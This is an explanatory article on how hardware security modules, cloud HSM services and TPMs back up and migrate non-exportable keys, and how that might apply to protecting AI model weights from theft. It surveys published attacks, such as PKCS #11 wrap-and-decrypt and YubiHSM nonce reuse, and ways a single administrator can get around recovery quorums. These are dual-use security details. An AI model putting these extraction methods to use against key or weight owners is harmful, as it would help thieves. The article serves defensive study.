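# Backup, disaster recovery and hardware migration of non-exportable model weights

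## What does it mean for a key or a set of weights to be non-exportable?

A secret is non-exportable when a protected device can use it but nobody, including the owner, can read it out. Banks, certificate authorities and cloud companies have kept cryptographic keys in such devices for decades. Security researchers now propose keeping the weights of advanced AI models the same way, so that an intruder who takes over a developer's computers still cannot steal the model. Devices break, buildings flood and companies open new sites, so for both keys and weights the hardware needs a permitted way to move the secret between machines. A thief may be able to use it too.

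### Keys, hardware security modules and weights

Encryption uses a key, a short random number often 256 bits long, to turn readable data (plaintext) into scrambled data (ciphertext) that is useless without the key. Signing keys come in pairs. A software company keeps a private key secret and uses it to compute a digital signature on each update, and customers' machines check the signature with the matching public key. Anyone who copies the private key can sign malicious updates that those machines will accept. The company may not notice, since copying a key leaves the original where it was.

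A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device for holding such keys. When a program sends it a file to sign, the HSM computes the signature internally and returns only the signature. According to Thales' *Security and Export of Key Material*, part of the manual for its Luna HSMs, the original Luna design kept keys inside the HSM except for backup and restore. For that purpose, Thales devised cloning, which copies a key directly from one HSM to another without exposing it in an ordinary computer's memory.

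The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training adjusts and that encode what the model can do. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, estimates that the largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organisation RAND, advises defenders to assume that a thief needs only 4 bits of each weight, because models still perform decently at that precision. A trillion weights would then take up 500 gigabytes, about sixteen billion times the size of a 256-bit key.

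RAND concentrates on weights because they are expensive to produce and easy to abuse. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights avoids that expense and needs only the computing power to run the model and a description of its architecture, which the weights may reveal. A company cannot revoke a copied model as it could a stolen signing key. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public cases of weight theft as of December 2025, but RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the leading ones of its day.

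A developer can encrypt terabytes of weights under one short data key, so that protecting the model on disk means protecting that key. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge that techniques for computing on encrypted data are not mature enough for large models. The weights therefore have to be in plaintext somewhere during inference, the computation that turns a prompt into an answer, and the hardware around them has to protect them.

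### Three claims under one word

"Non-exportable" can mean that the secret never leaves one device, that it never leaves in plaintext, or that it never leaves a set of approved devices. These claims differ considerably in strength.

The single-device claim is the strictest. The US standards agency NIST uses "non-exportable" in this sense in its guidelines on digital identity, where copying a login key to a second device, or backing it up somewhere else, counts as exporting it. Among passkeys, the login keys that many phones and laptops use in place of passwords, some stay on one device and others sync through a cloud account. According to NIST's *Syncable Authenticators*, an appendix to the guidelines, syncing "inherently means that the key can be exported". This rules synced keys out of the highest assurance level, though agencies may accept them one level down. Whether a key could be synced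 matters as well as whether it has been, and the passkey standard has a separate flag for each.

The ciphertext-only claim is much weaker. Programs commonly communicate with HSMs through a standard interface called PKCS #11, and Thales' *PKCS #11 Attributes* lists two of its key settings. A "sensitive" key cannot leave the HSM unencrypted. An "extractable" key can leave encrypted under another key, which is called wrapping. A key can have both settings, so its owner can truthfully claim that the HSM never reveals it even while a wrapped copy is stored on a file server. Under the standard, which the industry body OASIS publishes, an attempt to wrap a key with "extractable" switched off returns an error. Where wrapping is allowed, anyone who has both the wrapping key and the file can recover the original key.

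The approved-devices claim lies between them. Thales' *Universal Cloning* describes two things customers ask for: that their keys exist only in Luna HSMs, or only in Luna HSMs that they themselves control. The difference matters for theft because a thief can buy a Luna HSM. A shared secret, called the security domain, distinguishes a customer's own devices from everyone else's by marking a group of HSMs as allowed to exchange keys. Amazon's cloud HSM service has a similar restriction. AWS explains that keys can sync between clusters in different regions only if the owner created the clusters from the same backup, because only those clusters share the necessary "masking key".

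The stronger claims imply the weaker ones, but not the reverse. A key that never leaves its device never leaves the approved set, and a key that never leaves the approved set is never in plaintext outside it.

The software company's signing key shows how much the claims can differ within a single product. Suppose the company keeps the key in a partition of a Luna PCIe HSM 7. A partition is a section of the HSM with its own keys and rules. According to Thales' *Configuring the Partition for Cloning or Export of Private/Secret Keys*, two switches control where private keys may go. One allows cloning and the other allows wrapping. An administrator cannot have both on at once, which leaves three modes.

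| Mode | Where the private key can go | Never leaves one device | Never leaves approved devices | Never leaves in plaintext |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Backup (both switches off) | Nowhere | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cloning (the default) | Luna HSMs in the same security domain | No | Yes | Yes |
| Key Export (wrapping on) | An encrypted file | No | No | Yes |

In the default mode, the company might clone its key to a backup HSM in another city and to a second HSM that shares the daily work, so that three devices hold the key. The key is still non-exportable in the sense that Thales' customers ask for, but the company has exported it twice under NIST's definition, which was written for login keys.

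Two details on the same manual page show how much of this depends on administration. First, an administrator can forbid the creation of new keys in a partition and still clone keys into it, on the reasoning that a cloned key already existed within the domain. The unit of protection is therefore the domain, and Thales tells customers that their security administrators decide where keys can exist by controlling who receives the domain secret. Second, turning wrapping on always erases the partition, so nobody can convert a No Backup partition to Key Export and then take the old keys. Turning cloning on also erases it by default, but whoever sets up the partition can change that default in advance, so a buyer who relies on No Backup mode ought to ask how that option was set.

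### Hardware that could hold a model

Ordinary HSMs contain fairly simple cryptographic chips and cannot run a large model. The closest commercial technology is the trusted execution environment (TEE), a processor mode that shields running code and its memory from the host machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that even the core of the operating system cannot read the protected memory, and that debugging tools such as breakpoints and traces do not work inside a TEE. Intel, AMD and Amazon offer versions. AI models do most of their computation on accelerators, chips such as GPUs that are separate from the main processor, so the protection must cover them too. Some accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100, have their own TEE features, while others must rely on the main processor's protection.

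Attestation lets a machine prove to a remote party what it is and what software it is running. As the machine starts, the hardware measures the boot process, the operating system and the program, then signs a document containing the measurements. The developer compares these with the measurements of code it has already approved. If they match, a key service can hand over the data key (key release), and the machine can decrypt the weights. A match shows which code is running but not whether it is safe, so somebody still has to audit the code for ways to leak the weights. An attacker who obtained the hardware's signing key could also forge an attestation for a machine with no protection.

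Whether this is good enough depends on the attacker. RAND's report grades the protection of weights at five security levels. The lowest stops amateurs, as summarized in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). The highest, SL5, could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the world's most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, describes that adversary as the equivalent of 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach, but Thiergart and colleagues want AI developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. Today's accelerators fall short of it. Thiergart and colleagues point out that the manufacturers' threat models exclude physical attacks, so accelerators aren't meant to resist an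 intruder who gets the machine onto a workbench.

One proposed way to make weights non-exportable is the secure weight module (SWM), which *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) describes as a device that stores the weights and does all computation with them inside one tamper-resistant boundary. Its accelerator chip could only perform inference, and would have no operating system or general-purpose instructions that an attacker could use to copy the weights. Its memory would have a write-once store for the weights and a separate area for inputs, intermediate values and outputs, with fixed pathways between them that keep weight data out of the separate area. An independent monitor would check that the chip executes only valid operations. Users outside the module could access only a minimal interface for requesting inference and perhaps a few other functions.

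Gekker and colleagues argue that even an advanced TEE deployment relies on dozens of components, and that a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. A single-purpose device has fewer places for such a flaw, and engineers have a better chance of formally verifying it, which means proving mathematically that the design does what it should.

An SWM is hard to build, though, and comparing it to an HSM makes it look somewhat better than it is. The enclosure has to hold what amounts to a full GPU. It also has to withstand state attackers, whom the existing US standard for tamper resistance, FIPS 140-3, does not explicitly cover. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates from leading firms that this part alone would take 18 months to four years. The interface is a deeper problem. Decades of cryptographic research support the belief that an HSM's signatures do not reveal the key, but no such body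 of work exists for inference. A model's answers contain information about the model, so an attacker who collects enough of them can train an imitation, a technique called distillation, even if the SWM keeps the weights in perfectly. Gekker and colleagues think the full module is probably several years from production.

The idea is older than their paper. People discussing AI safety in online forums have imagined an HSM for machine learning that accepts weights and runs inference but has no way to export the weights, perhaps even on a customer's premises. In 2024, RAND recommended developing something similar. Its version would allow fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) as well as inference, which does not fit easily with a store that can be written only once.

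### Why owners need copies

Owners build permitted paths for four reasons. They want a backup in case an error or an attack destroys the working copy, and they want to be able to resume service after losing an entire site. They also have to replace hardware as it fails or ages, and to provision new clusters by loading the secret onto machines that have never held it. HSM customers already have most of these needs. Thales' *Cloning Keys Between Luna 6, Luna 7, and Luna Cloud HSM* lists uses that include moving to a newer generation of device, moving keys into or out of the cloud, and keeping a live backup in the cloud.

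The need to copy is probably stronger for weights than for keys. RAND expected that serving a model to the public would take many devices, each holding the same weights. The owner of a widely used model therefore cannot make the single-device claim, however good the hardware is, and can make at most the approved-devices claim. Tamper protection adds to the need for backups, because a module that erases its contents when it detects an intruder will also erase them on a false alarm. If that module held the only copy, the developer would lose the model.

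Existing guidance restricts copying but does not ban it, because every developer needs to copy its weights. At the third of its five security levels and above, RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve each full copy of the weights, such as one for a new data center, and that no more than 20 people be able to make copies. Thiergart and colleagues propose using encrypted physical media for large transfers between Weight Enclaves, the isolated single-building networks that hold the most sensitive models. Pattern Labs and Anthropic do not cover storage and backup in their design, but they warn that insecure backups may compromise the confidentiality of the weights.

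RAND's rules for SL5 are in tension. RAND calls for an irrecoverable key policy, under which data is lost forever if its key is lost, but it also expects a fleet of devices with identical contents. It left open how the weights would get from one device to the next, including "whether and how to allow copying the weights". Two years later, Gekker and colleagues ask for secure patching, firmware updates and key rotation over the life of a module, but they do not discuss how to back one up or what to do when it fails.

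## How do hardware security modules copy keys that are not supposed to leave?

To copy a key without exposing it, an HSM encrypts it under a second key that the destination already holds or can obtain. The copy is only as safe as the second key. Products differ mainly in where they keep that second key, which may be on tokens in a safe, in a file on an ordinary computer, inside a cloud provider's hardware or in the destination's own chip.

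### Which keys to copy

Some keys need no copy because the owner can issue new ones. In *Recommendation for Key Management*, a draft revision of NIST's general guidance on keys, Barker and Barker (2025) point out that saving a key increases the risk of compromise. If an organization can carry on by switching to a new key, they write, it may do better not to save the old one. Otherwise, it has to back the key up, archive it or design the system so that it can derive the key again.

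The draft permits backups of nearly all the 29 types of key it covers, but requires none. The main exception is the private signature key, because a second copy casts doubt on who made a signature. Barker and Barker accept that some signing keys warrant a backup anyway, such as those of a certificate authority, which signs the certificates that link public keys to their owners. The signing key's owner must keep control of any such backup.

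By this advice, the software company in the earlier example should be reluctant to back up its signing key. If the key were lost, the company could generate a new one, provided its customers' machines will accept the new public key. A key that encrypts stored data is different, because losing the key means losing the data. The draft permits backups of such keys, which would include the data key for a set of weights.

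Restoring a key from a backup can be risky. Stateful hash-based signatures, for example, use up a series of one-time keys, and the HSM has to record which ones it has used. Restoring an old backup also restores an old record, so the HSM might use the same one-time key twice, which can let an attacker forge signatures. Barker and Barker ask for additional protection for these backups in a December 2025 draft. NIST's *Key Management Guidelines*, updated that month, still list Revision 5 as the final text.

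### Cloning between two devices

Before a Luna HSM can clone keys, somebody has to initialize a partition and give it a domain secret. According to Thales' *Domain Planning and Key Cloning*, the form of the secret depends on how people log in to the HSM. With password login, the owner makes up a text string and types it in. With multifactor login, the HSM generates the secret and writes it, encrypted, to a physical token called a red iKey. The owner can also split the secret across N red iKeys and give them to different people, any M of whom must then come together before another device can join the domain.

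The crypto officer, the role that manages the keys in a partition, carries out the cloning. The officer connects to both partitions from one client program, logs in to the source, chooses the keys and enters the credential for the target. The protocol checks that the two domain secrets match. If they do, the source sends the keys in encrypted form, and the target decrypts and stores them. The keys are in plaintext only inside the two HSMs. The holders of the red iKeys approve a device once, when it joins the domain, and do not approve each copy that it later receives.

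A thief would therefore need a compatible Luna HSM, the domain secret and the crypto officer's credential for a partition that holds the key. That partition could be on a backup HSM in another city, which may be easier to reach than the one in daily use.

A Luna partition can never allow both cloning and export of private keys. Thales does not explain why, but the reason is probably that such a partition could be used to export keys from all the others in its domain. A crypto officer could clone a key into it from a partition that forbids export, then wrap the key into a file. The rule prevents this because a partition that can receive a cloned private key cannot export it. Switching on wrapping also erases the partition, so nobody can clone a key into it first and change modes afterwards.

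Key Export mode suits a company that makes keys for other devices. The HSM generates a key pair, wraps it for the device that will use it, then deletes its own copy. A partition in this mode cannot belong to a high-availability group, in which several partitions hold the same keys and share the work. Thales recommends No Backup mode for keys that are short-lived and easy to replace, which is consistent with the NIST draft.

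These restrictions apply only to the private keys in key pairs. Even in No Backup mode, the HSM can still clone and wrap other objects, including symmetric keys, which use the same value to encrypt and decrypt. The data key for a set of weights would normally be symmetric, so an owner who wanted to confine it to one Luna HSM would have to check other settings as well.

Older Luna firmware gives each partition one domain, and changing it means reinitializing the partition, which destroys its contents. It also rules out cloning between HSMs that use multifactor login and those that use passwords. The owner of a key under red iKeys could therefore be sure that the key had never been anywhere less secure. Newer firmware relaxes both rules. A partition can now have up to three domains, and the owner can type in the secrets for the extra domains even on an HSM that uses tokens. This makes it much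 easier to migrate keys to new hardware or to the cloud, but to have the old assurance, the owner now has to check that nobody has added a domain with weaker protection.

### Wrapping a key into a file

The YubiHSM 2, a small HSM from Yubico, copies keys through encrypted files. Each key in the device has its own list of permissions, called capabilities. The backup instructions in Yubico's *YubiHSM 2* include a complete example, which would go as follows for the software company's signing key.

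1. The administrator generates a 2048-bit RSA key inside the first YubiHSM. It gets three capabilities: signing, decrypting and "exportable-under-wrap". Without the last of these, the device would never export it.
2. The administrator asks the device for 32 random bytes and saves them in a file on the host computer. These 256 bits are the wrap key.
3. The administrator imports the wrap key into the first YubiHSM and gives it the capabilities to export and import wrapped objects. The wrap key also gets a second list, its delegated capabilities, which contains all three capabilities of the signing key.
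4. The YubiHSM encrypts the signing key under the wrap key and returns the result as a file.
5. The administrator imports the same wrap key, with the same two lists, into a second YubiHSM.
6. The administrator loads the encrypted file into the second YubiHSM, which decrypts it internally and stores the signing key under its original ID number.

A wrap key can export an object only if the wrap key's delegated capabilities include all of the object's own capabilities. If the company had left decrypting off the list in step 3, the device would not have exported the signing key, because that key can also decrypt. An administrator can use this rule to create a wrap key that moves only keys limited to signing. The rule also causes incomplete backups. Yubico's setup tool can export everything in the device at once, but it leaves out any object that the wrap key does not fully cover.

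In this example, the signing key is never in plaintext outside the two devices, but the wrap key sits in a plaintext file on the host from step 2 until somebody deletes it. A thief who obtains both that file and the file containing the encrypted signing key can decrypt the signing key on an ordinary computer, without a YubiHSM, because the encryption scheme is based on a public standard (AES-CCM). A thief with only the wrap key would still need the encrypted file or a login that is allowed to export.

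Yubico's setup tool can split the wrap key into shares for several custodians and set the minimum number of shares needed to reassemble it. This protects the wrap key in storage. But the tool splits and reassembles the key in software on the host, and Yubico notes that the YubiHSM itself does not handle the shares. The whole wrap key is therefore present on an ordinary computer during both steps, and malware there could copy it without the custodians noticing.

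A key can also be exportable without its owner asking for it. Microsoft's certificate authority software does not mark the keys it creates as exportable. But when it creates a root key on a YubiHSM 2, Yubico's software adds "exportable-under-wrap" by default so that backups will work. An auditor who looked only at the Windows settings could wrongly conclude that the key cannot leave the device.

### Backups that a cloud provider holds

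AWS CloudHSM backs up and restores keys without customers handling the backup file or the key that decrypts it. Customers rent HSMs in clusters, and every HSM in a cluster holds the same keys. Each HSM encrypts its data before sending a backup to the service, and AWS states that it cannot decrypt the backups because it has no access to the key. According to study notes from the training site Tutorials Dojo, the HSM encrypts the data under a temporary key, then encrypts that key under a persistent one. When a customer adds an HSM to an existing cluster, AWS automatically restores the latest backup onto it, so replacing a failed device takes almost no effort.

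According to an AWS guide from April 2026, an administrator can copy a cluster to another region by copying a backup there and creating a new cluster from it. The new cluster starts with the users and keys that the original had at the time of the backup. Keys that the customer creates afterwards are not copied automatically, so the administrator has to replicate them with the masking key that both clusters share.

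All of this works for keys marked non-exportable, which AWS defines as keys that can never leave the device in plaintext. In the guide's example, the administrator copies a 256-bit key from one region to the other with "extractable" switched off. That setting stops users from wrapping the key but does not block AWS's own backup and synchronization.

AWS limits where backups can be restored. According to an answer on its help forum, *Usage of private key after cluster initialization*, customers cannot download the backups, which restore only to authentic HSMs in the AWS cloud and in the customer's own account. A backup also cannot move from the ordinary AWS regions to the separate ones for the US government, China or European sovereign use.

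Authorization is looser. The guide's procedure involves no quorum, so an administrator of the customer's cloud account who has full CloudHSM permissions can make the copy alone. A thief who took over that administrator's login could do the same, but could not use the keys in the cloned cluster until they had the password of one of its users, who are the same as the original cluster's.

The thief might need only an old password, though, because the clone starts with the passwords from the time of the backup. AWS warns customers that they have to change passwords on each cluster separately. According to Tutorials Dojo, the service keeps backups for 90 days by default, so a password that the owner replaced a month ago could still work on a cluster created from an older backup.

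### Splitting a recovery secret among several people

Microsoft and Entrust let the customer hold the means of recovery, and both split it so that no one person has all of it. Microsoft uses a method called Shamir's Secret Sharing. In the simplest case, where any two holders are enough, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. Each holder gets one point on the line. Two points determine the line and therefore the secret, while one point reveals nothing, since a line through it could cross the axis at any height. For a quorum of M, the line becomes a polynomial of degree M − 1:

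f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₘ₋₁xᴹ⁻¹

The secret s is the polynomial's value at x = 0, the other coefficients are random, and M points are needed to determine the polynomial. Real systems use a finite set of numbers so that every possible secret remains equally likely to anyone with fewer than M points.

Azure Managed HSM customers do not need these shares for everyday failures, because Microsoft runs three copies of each customer's HSM on different servers. Microsoft's *Key sovereignty, availability, performance, and scalability in Managed HSM* describes how a replacement joins them. Service code starts on a new server inside a TEE and uses attestation to prove to one of the surviving copies that Microsoft's Managed HSM team signed it. That copy then shares its ownership credentials and data encryption key. The two HSMs also agree on an encryption key, so the service code carries their messages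 but cannot read them. No one at Microsoft or the customer has to approve this. The main safeguard is the team's code-signing key, and a thief who could sign a malicious version of the service code would be well placed to join the group.

If all three copies fail together, the customer needs the security domain. In Azure, this is an encrypted file containing what is needed to rebuild the HSM, including the owner's key, the credentials and an initial backup. The customer must download it before the HSM goes into service. To do so, the customer generates at least three RSA key pairs, sends Microsoft the public keys and chooses the quorum, which is the number of private keys needed to decrypt the file. Microsoft recommends a quorum of at least three people, although its example uses two out of four. It also tells customers to store the private keys offline in separate places.

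Recovery requires the security domain, a quorum of the private keys and a full backup of the lost HSM. In Microsoft's procedure, the customer creates a new HSM, which generates a key pair for the transfer and releases the public key. A program on the customer's own computer then decrypts the security domain with the quorum's keys and re-encrypts it for the new HSM. The customer uploads the result and restores the backup. The customer should do the decryption on a machine with no network connection, because the contents of the security domain are briefly in plaintext there.

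Microsoft warns that an attacker with a compromised security domain might create their own Managed HSM and use it with the key backups to decrypt the customer's data. Managed HSM lacks the restriction to the customer's own account that AWS applies.

A single administrator can get around the customer's quorum, which Microsoft advertises as a requirement for recovery so that no one can act alone. Under Microsoft's instructions for replacing lost keys, any user with the Managed HSM Administrator role can download the security domain again under a new set of key pairs. An administrator who generated all the new pairs would have the entire quorum and would then need only a backup. Microsoft calls the role highly privileged and recommends alerts on this download. Replacing the key pairs also does not lock out someone who stole the old ones, because the security domain itself stays the same and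 the old keys still open old copies of it.

Entrust's nShield HSMs have a similar weakness with old copies, but they keep most keys outside the HSM. Entrust's *nShield Security World v13.9.6 Management Guide* (2026) describes a "Security World", a group of HSMs that share one master key. The HSMs encrypt all the customer's other keys under this master key, directly or through a further layer, and store them as files on ordinary computers. The customer backs up these files along with their other data. Entrust writes that the files are useless to an attacker without the master key.

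Moving the master key to a new HSM requires recovery data, which is another encrypted file, and a set of administrator smart cards. Each card holds a fragment of the keys that protect the recovery data. When an HSM fails, the customer connects a replacement, presents a quorum of the cards and loads the master key from the recovery data. The new HSM can then use all the existing key files. Customers follow the same procedure to add capacity or upgrade firmware, so the cards have to leave the safe for routine work as well as emergencies. As with Luna's red iKeys, the holders approve the device, not the individual keys it will be able to use.

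For keys that need more protection, the customer can create a separate set of operator cards, whose holders must authorize the use of those keys. Entrust recommends that the total number of cards be less than twice the quorum, as in three out of five or five out of nine, so that anyone holding a quorum knows the remaining cards cannot form a second one. If the quorum were three out of six, a thief could collect three cards while the owner still held the other three.

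Entrust acknowledges that an attacker with the administrator cards and a copy of the recovery data could re-create the whole Security World. Replacing the cards removes the recovery data from the host, but the old cards still work with any old copy on a backup tape. Entrust therefore advises customers to destroy the contents of the old cards immediately. Customers can choose not to create recovery data for especially important keys, but they must decide when they create each key, because nobody can add recovery data later or securely remove it. The master key always has recovery data.

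Some regulations require keys to stay physically inside an HSM, and nShield offers internal storage for this. Entrust recommends against using it unless the customer has no choice. It argues that internal storage adds no security to keys that are already encrypted, makes recovery harder and exposes the administrator cards to more risk. Entrust's argument conflicts with the intuition behind the single-device claim, but it depends on the cards and the master key being safe.

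### Deciding at creation whether a key may move

A trusted platform module (TPM) is a small security chip in most modern PCs. It does for one computer some of what an HSM does for a company. The TPM 2.0 specification, from an industry body called the Trusted Computing Group (TCG), includes a duplication command for copying keys. Whether a key can be duplicated depends on attributes that its creator sets when making it and that nobody, including the owner, can change afterwards.

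Keys in a TPM form a tree, in which each parent key encrypts its children. To duplicate a key, the TPM encrypts it for a new parent, usually on another machine. The *tpm2_duplicate* manual page, from the open-source toolkit tpm2-tools, describes how to transfer an RSA key from one TPM to another. The administrator creates a new parent key on the destination and copies its public half to the source. The source TPM creates the RSA key with a policy that permits duplication, encrypts it for the new parent and outputs the result. Only the destination TPM has the parent's private half, so no one who intercepts the files can read the key.

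In the code that accompanies TCG's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2014), the command for duplicating a key returns an error if the key has the attribute "fixedParent". Such a key can still move along with its parent, unless it also has the attribute "fixedTPM". For keys that are allowed to move, the attribute "encryptedDuplication" requires the user to name a real parent and add an inner layer of encryption. If the key's creator doesn't set this attribute, the TPM can output the private key in plaintext to anyone who satisfies the key's policy.

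The security of a key that may move therefore depends heavily on its policy. According to the reference note *TPM2_Duplicate()*, the source needs only the public half of the new parent. A public key looks the same whether its private half is in a TPM or on a laptop, and the command does not check which. A thief who satisfied a loosely written policy could name their own key as the new parent and decrypt the duplicated key in software.

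The creator can close this gap by naming the permitted parent in the policy, as the example in tpm2-tools' *tpm2_policyduplicationselect* does. The creator must then choose the destination before creating the key, which is awkward if the copy is meant for a site that does not exist yet.

### The mechanisms compared

The table covers the documented procedures. It leaves out attacks on the copying functions, some of which have extracted keys without any of the approvals in the last column.

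| Mechanism | What leaves the device | What limits the destination | Who can authorize the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna cloning | The key, encrypted for another Luna HSM | The domain secret, and cloning switched on at both ends | Holders of the domain secret admit the device; the crypto officer then makes the copies |
| YubiHSM 2 wrapping | A file encrypted under the wrap key | Nothing, for anyone who has the wrap key | Anyone with a login that may export and a suitable wrap key in the device |
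| AWS CloudHSM backup | An encrypted backup, which AWS stores | Authentic HSMs in the AWS cloud and in the customer's account | One administrator of the cloud account |
| Azure Managed HSM recovery | The encrypted security domain and an encrypted backup | Managed HSMs, in any account | A quorum of key holders, or one administrator who downloads the security domain again |
| nShield Security World | Encrypted key files and recovery data | HSMs that have loaded the master key | A quorum of administrator cards for each new HSM |
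| TPM 2.0 duplication | The key, normally encrypted for a new parent | The new parent, if the policy names one | Anyone who satisfies the key's policy, unless its attributes forbid copying |

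## How have the copying functions of hardware security modules been attacked?

In most published attacks on copying functions, an attacker whose login permits ordinary use of a key finds a series of legitimate commands that makes the device reveal the key, without breaking the encryption. According to *A Formally Verified Configuration for Hardware Security Modules in the Cloud* (Focardi and Luccio, 2021), Longley and Rigby discovered the first such attack in the early 1990s. The device in that attack later turned out to be an HSM that Eracom had made for cash machine networks.

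Focardi and Luccio show why copying a key is worse than using it with the example of an intruder who gains temporary access to a certificate authority's HSM. The intruder can sign false certificates, but the authority can revoke those once it notices. If the intruder leaves with the authority's root key, the authority has to revoke that key, which invalidates every certificate it signed. A copied key also works without further contact with the HSM, so the theft is much harder to detect.

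### The wrap-and-decrypt conflict

PKCS #11, the standard interface to HSMs, gives each key a list of permissions, including one to wrap other keys and one to decrypt data. Clulow (2003), in *On the Security of PKCS #11*, pointed out that the standard lets a single key have both.

Suppose the software company has made its signing key s extractable so that it can back it up, and the same HSM holds a key w with both permissions. An intruder on the company's build server can have the HSM wrap s under w, then submit the result as ordinary data to decrypt:

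Decrypt(w, Wrap(w, s)) = s

An intruder who can use a key with both wrap and decrypt permissions can have the HSM encrypt a signing key under that key, then decrypt the result. The HSM returns the signing key in plaintext. Both commands work as documented, and the HSM cannot distinguish a wrapped key from any other ciphertext. If no key has both permissions, the intruder may be able to create one.

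The obvious defense is to ensure that no key can both wrap and decrypt, but this is hard to enforce because PKCS #11 attaches permissions to each stored copy of a key and not to the key itself. Someone could turn off one permission before turning on the other. Wrapped files also carry no record of what the key was for, so an intruder could import the same file twice, once as a wrapping key and once as a key for decrypting data. Focardi and Luccio add that the two copies could be on different HSMs that share a wrapping key, so neither HSM would hold a key with conflicting roles. An owner who opens a second site with the same keys creates this situation.

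A key that can both encrypt and unwrap creates a similar conflict, because an intruder can use it to import a wrapping key whose value they already know.

Clulow also found that the standard allowed a device to wrap a key under any public key the caller supplied, including one whose private half the caller held. TPM duplication has the same weakness when a key's policy does not name the new parent. In both cases, the device needs a way to check that a public key belongs to an approved destination.

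Switching "extractable" off stops all these attacks, but it also rules out backup by wrapping. It did not fully protect keys in 2003, when Clulow showed that an intruder could use a command for deriving new keys to make thousands of variants of a target key, which greatly reduced the work of guessing it. The search took about 2³⁹ attempts, which a machine that other researchers had already built from a $1,000 circuit board could complete in 22 hours. That attack depended on the short keys of DES, a cipher that is now obsolete, whereas the wrap-and-decrypt attack works on keys of any length.

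### Tests of commercial devices

In *Attacking and Fixing PKCS#11 Security Tokens* (2010), Bortolozzo, Centenaro and colleagues tested real products for these flaws. Their tool, Tookan, sent commands to a device to find out which functions it supported, then built a model of its interface. A model checker, a program that systematically searches possible sequences of commands, looked for a sequence that would reveal a protected key. Tookan then tried the sequence on the device to rule out attacks that worked only in the model.

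Nine of the 17 devices were vulnerable, and the other eight had severely restricted functionality. By the time of Steel's talk *Attacking and Fixing PKCS#11 Security Tokens* (2011), the count was ten out of 18. The project's web page, from the Venice research group secgroup, reports that every device that could wrap sensitive keys was vulnerable, which means that none of these products could both copy sensitive keys and keep them secure. The others were safe from these attacks because they lacked the function.

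The page lists the first attack that Tookan found on each of the ten vulnerable devices, and only three of these attacks were forms of wrap-and-decrypt. The other seven devices returned a key that should be unreadable under the standard, although some of them had wrapping flaws too. All 18 devices tested were USB tokens and smart cards, so the results do not show how many of the larger HSMs in banks and data centers had the same flaws. The researchers also tested two software products, one of them a simulator of an Eracom HSM, and wrap-and-decrypt worked on both.

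Bortolozzo and colleagues also published a secure configuration that needed no new cryptography. But *How to wrap it up* (Dax, Künnemann and colleagues, 2019) found that even the most capable secure configurations before its own either limited the transfer of keys between devices or left some keys with fewer permissions after the transfer. A restored key might therefore lack the permissions needed for its original use.

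### Wrapping only under trusted keys

PKCS #11 has one built-in remedy, which lets an owner mark a key so that the HSM will wrap it only under a "trusted" key. Only the security officer, who administers the device, can designate a key as trusted, so an intruder with an ordinary login cannot create a suitable wrapping key.

The setting is optional, and Focardi and Luccio criticize the standard for not explaining how to create or manage trusted keys. They propose five rules:

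1. Every sensitive key must either be non-extractable or carry the mark that restricts it to trusted wrapping keys.
2. The security officer may trust only keys that a designated key manager created.
3. Trusted keys may wrap and unwrap other keys but must never encrypt or decrypt data.
4. Trusted keys must themselves be non-extractable.
5. The key manager must generate them inside the HSM and not import them.

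Focardi and Luccio modeled a substantial part of PKCS #11 in Tamarin, a program for proving security properties of protocols. They proved that under these rules, an intruder with full access as an ordinary user cannot extract a sensitive key. Owners can apply the rules without changing the standard, and AWS CloudHSM already has the access controls they require.

The fourth rule creates a problem for backups. Trusted keys have to be non-extractable because somebody who wrapped one could import it again with different permissions. An owner can back up every other key by wrapping it under the trusted key, but needs another way to copy the trusted key itself. Focardi and Luccio suggest using the synchronization between HSMs that cloud providers offer outside the standard. Their proof does not cover this synchronization, although recovering the other keys depends on it.

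The proof also assumes that security officers and key managers follow the rules and that no intruder has their logins.

### Binding a key's permissions to the wrapped copy

Another approach is to include a key's permissions in the wrapped file and authenticate them, so that the import fails if anyone has changed them. The usual method is authenticated encryption, which hides data and detects changes to it. It can fail badly if the interface gives callers too much control, as the original YubiHSM's did. *Analysis of Key Wrapping APIs* (Scerri and Stanley-Oakes, 2016) proposed a secure version of PKCS #11 that combines authenticated permissions with a strict separation between wrapping keys and keys for other purposes.

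The YubiHSM was a $500 device that protected the keys of Yubikeys, small USB devices that generate one-time passwords. It encrypted each Yubikey's key under a master key, and an authentication server stored the results as files. Künnemann and Steel, in *YubiSecure?*, found that an intruder on the server could decrypt these files if the YubiHSM was in its default configuration. The encryption used the master key k and a number n to generate a stream of bits S, then combined the stream with the message m by exclusive-or, an operation that reverses itself when repeated:

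c = m ⊕ S(k, n)
c ⊕ S(k, n) = m

This is secure only if nobody can obtain the same stream twice, but the YubiHSM let the caller choose n. The intruder could therefore use an encryption command to decrypt the files, even though Yubico had deliberately left out any command that would decrypt them and return their contents.

Yubico issued a security advisory in February 2012. Owners could not disable the command, because they needed it to set up new Yubikeys. One solution Künnemann and Steel proposed was to use two YubiHSMs with the same master key. One would set up Yubikeys on an isolated computer, and the other would check passwords on the authentication server, with every other command disabled. They proved that an intruder on the authentication server could not obtain the keys, although their model simplified exclusive-or. The owner would have to guard a second copy of the master key.

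PKCS #11 later had the same flaw. Version 2.40, published in 2015, added authenticated encryption but let the application choose the number n. Dax and colleagues proposed that the device generate this number, for example from a unique device identifier and a running counter, so that two devices with the same key would never use the same number. A device would have to be restored from an old backup without resetting the counter, for the same reason as with stateful signatures.

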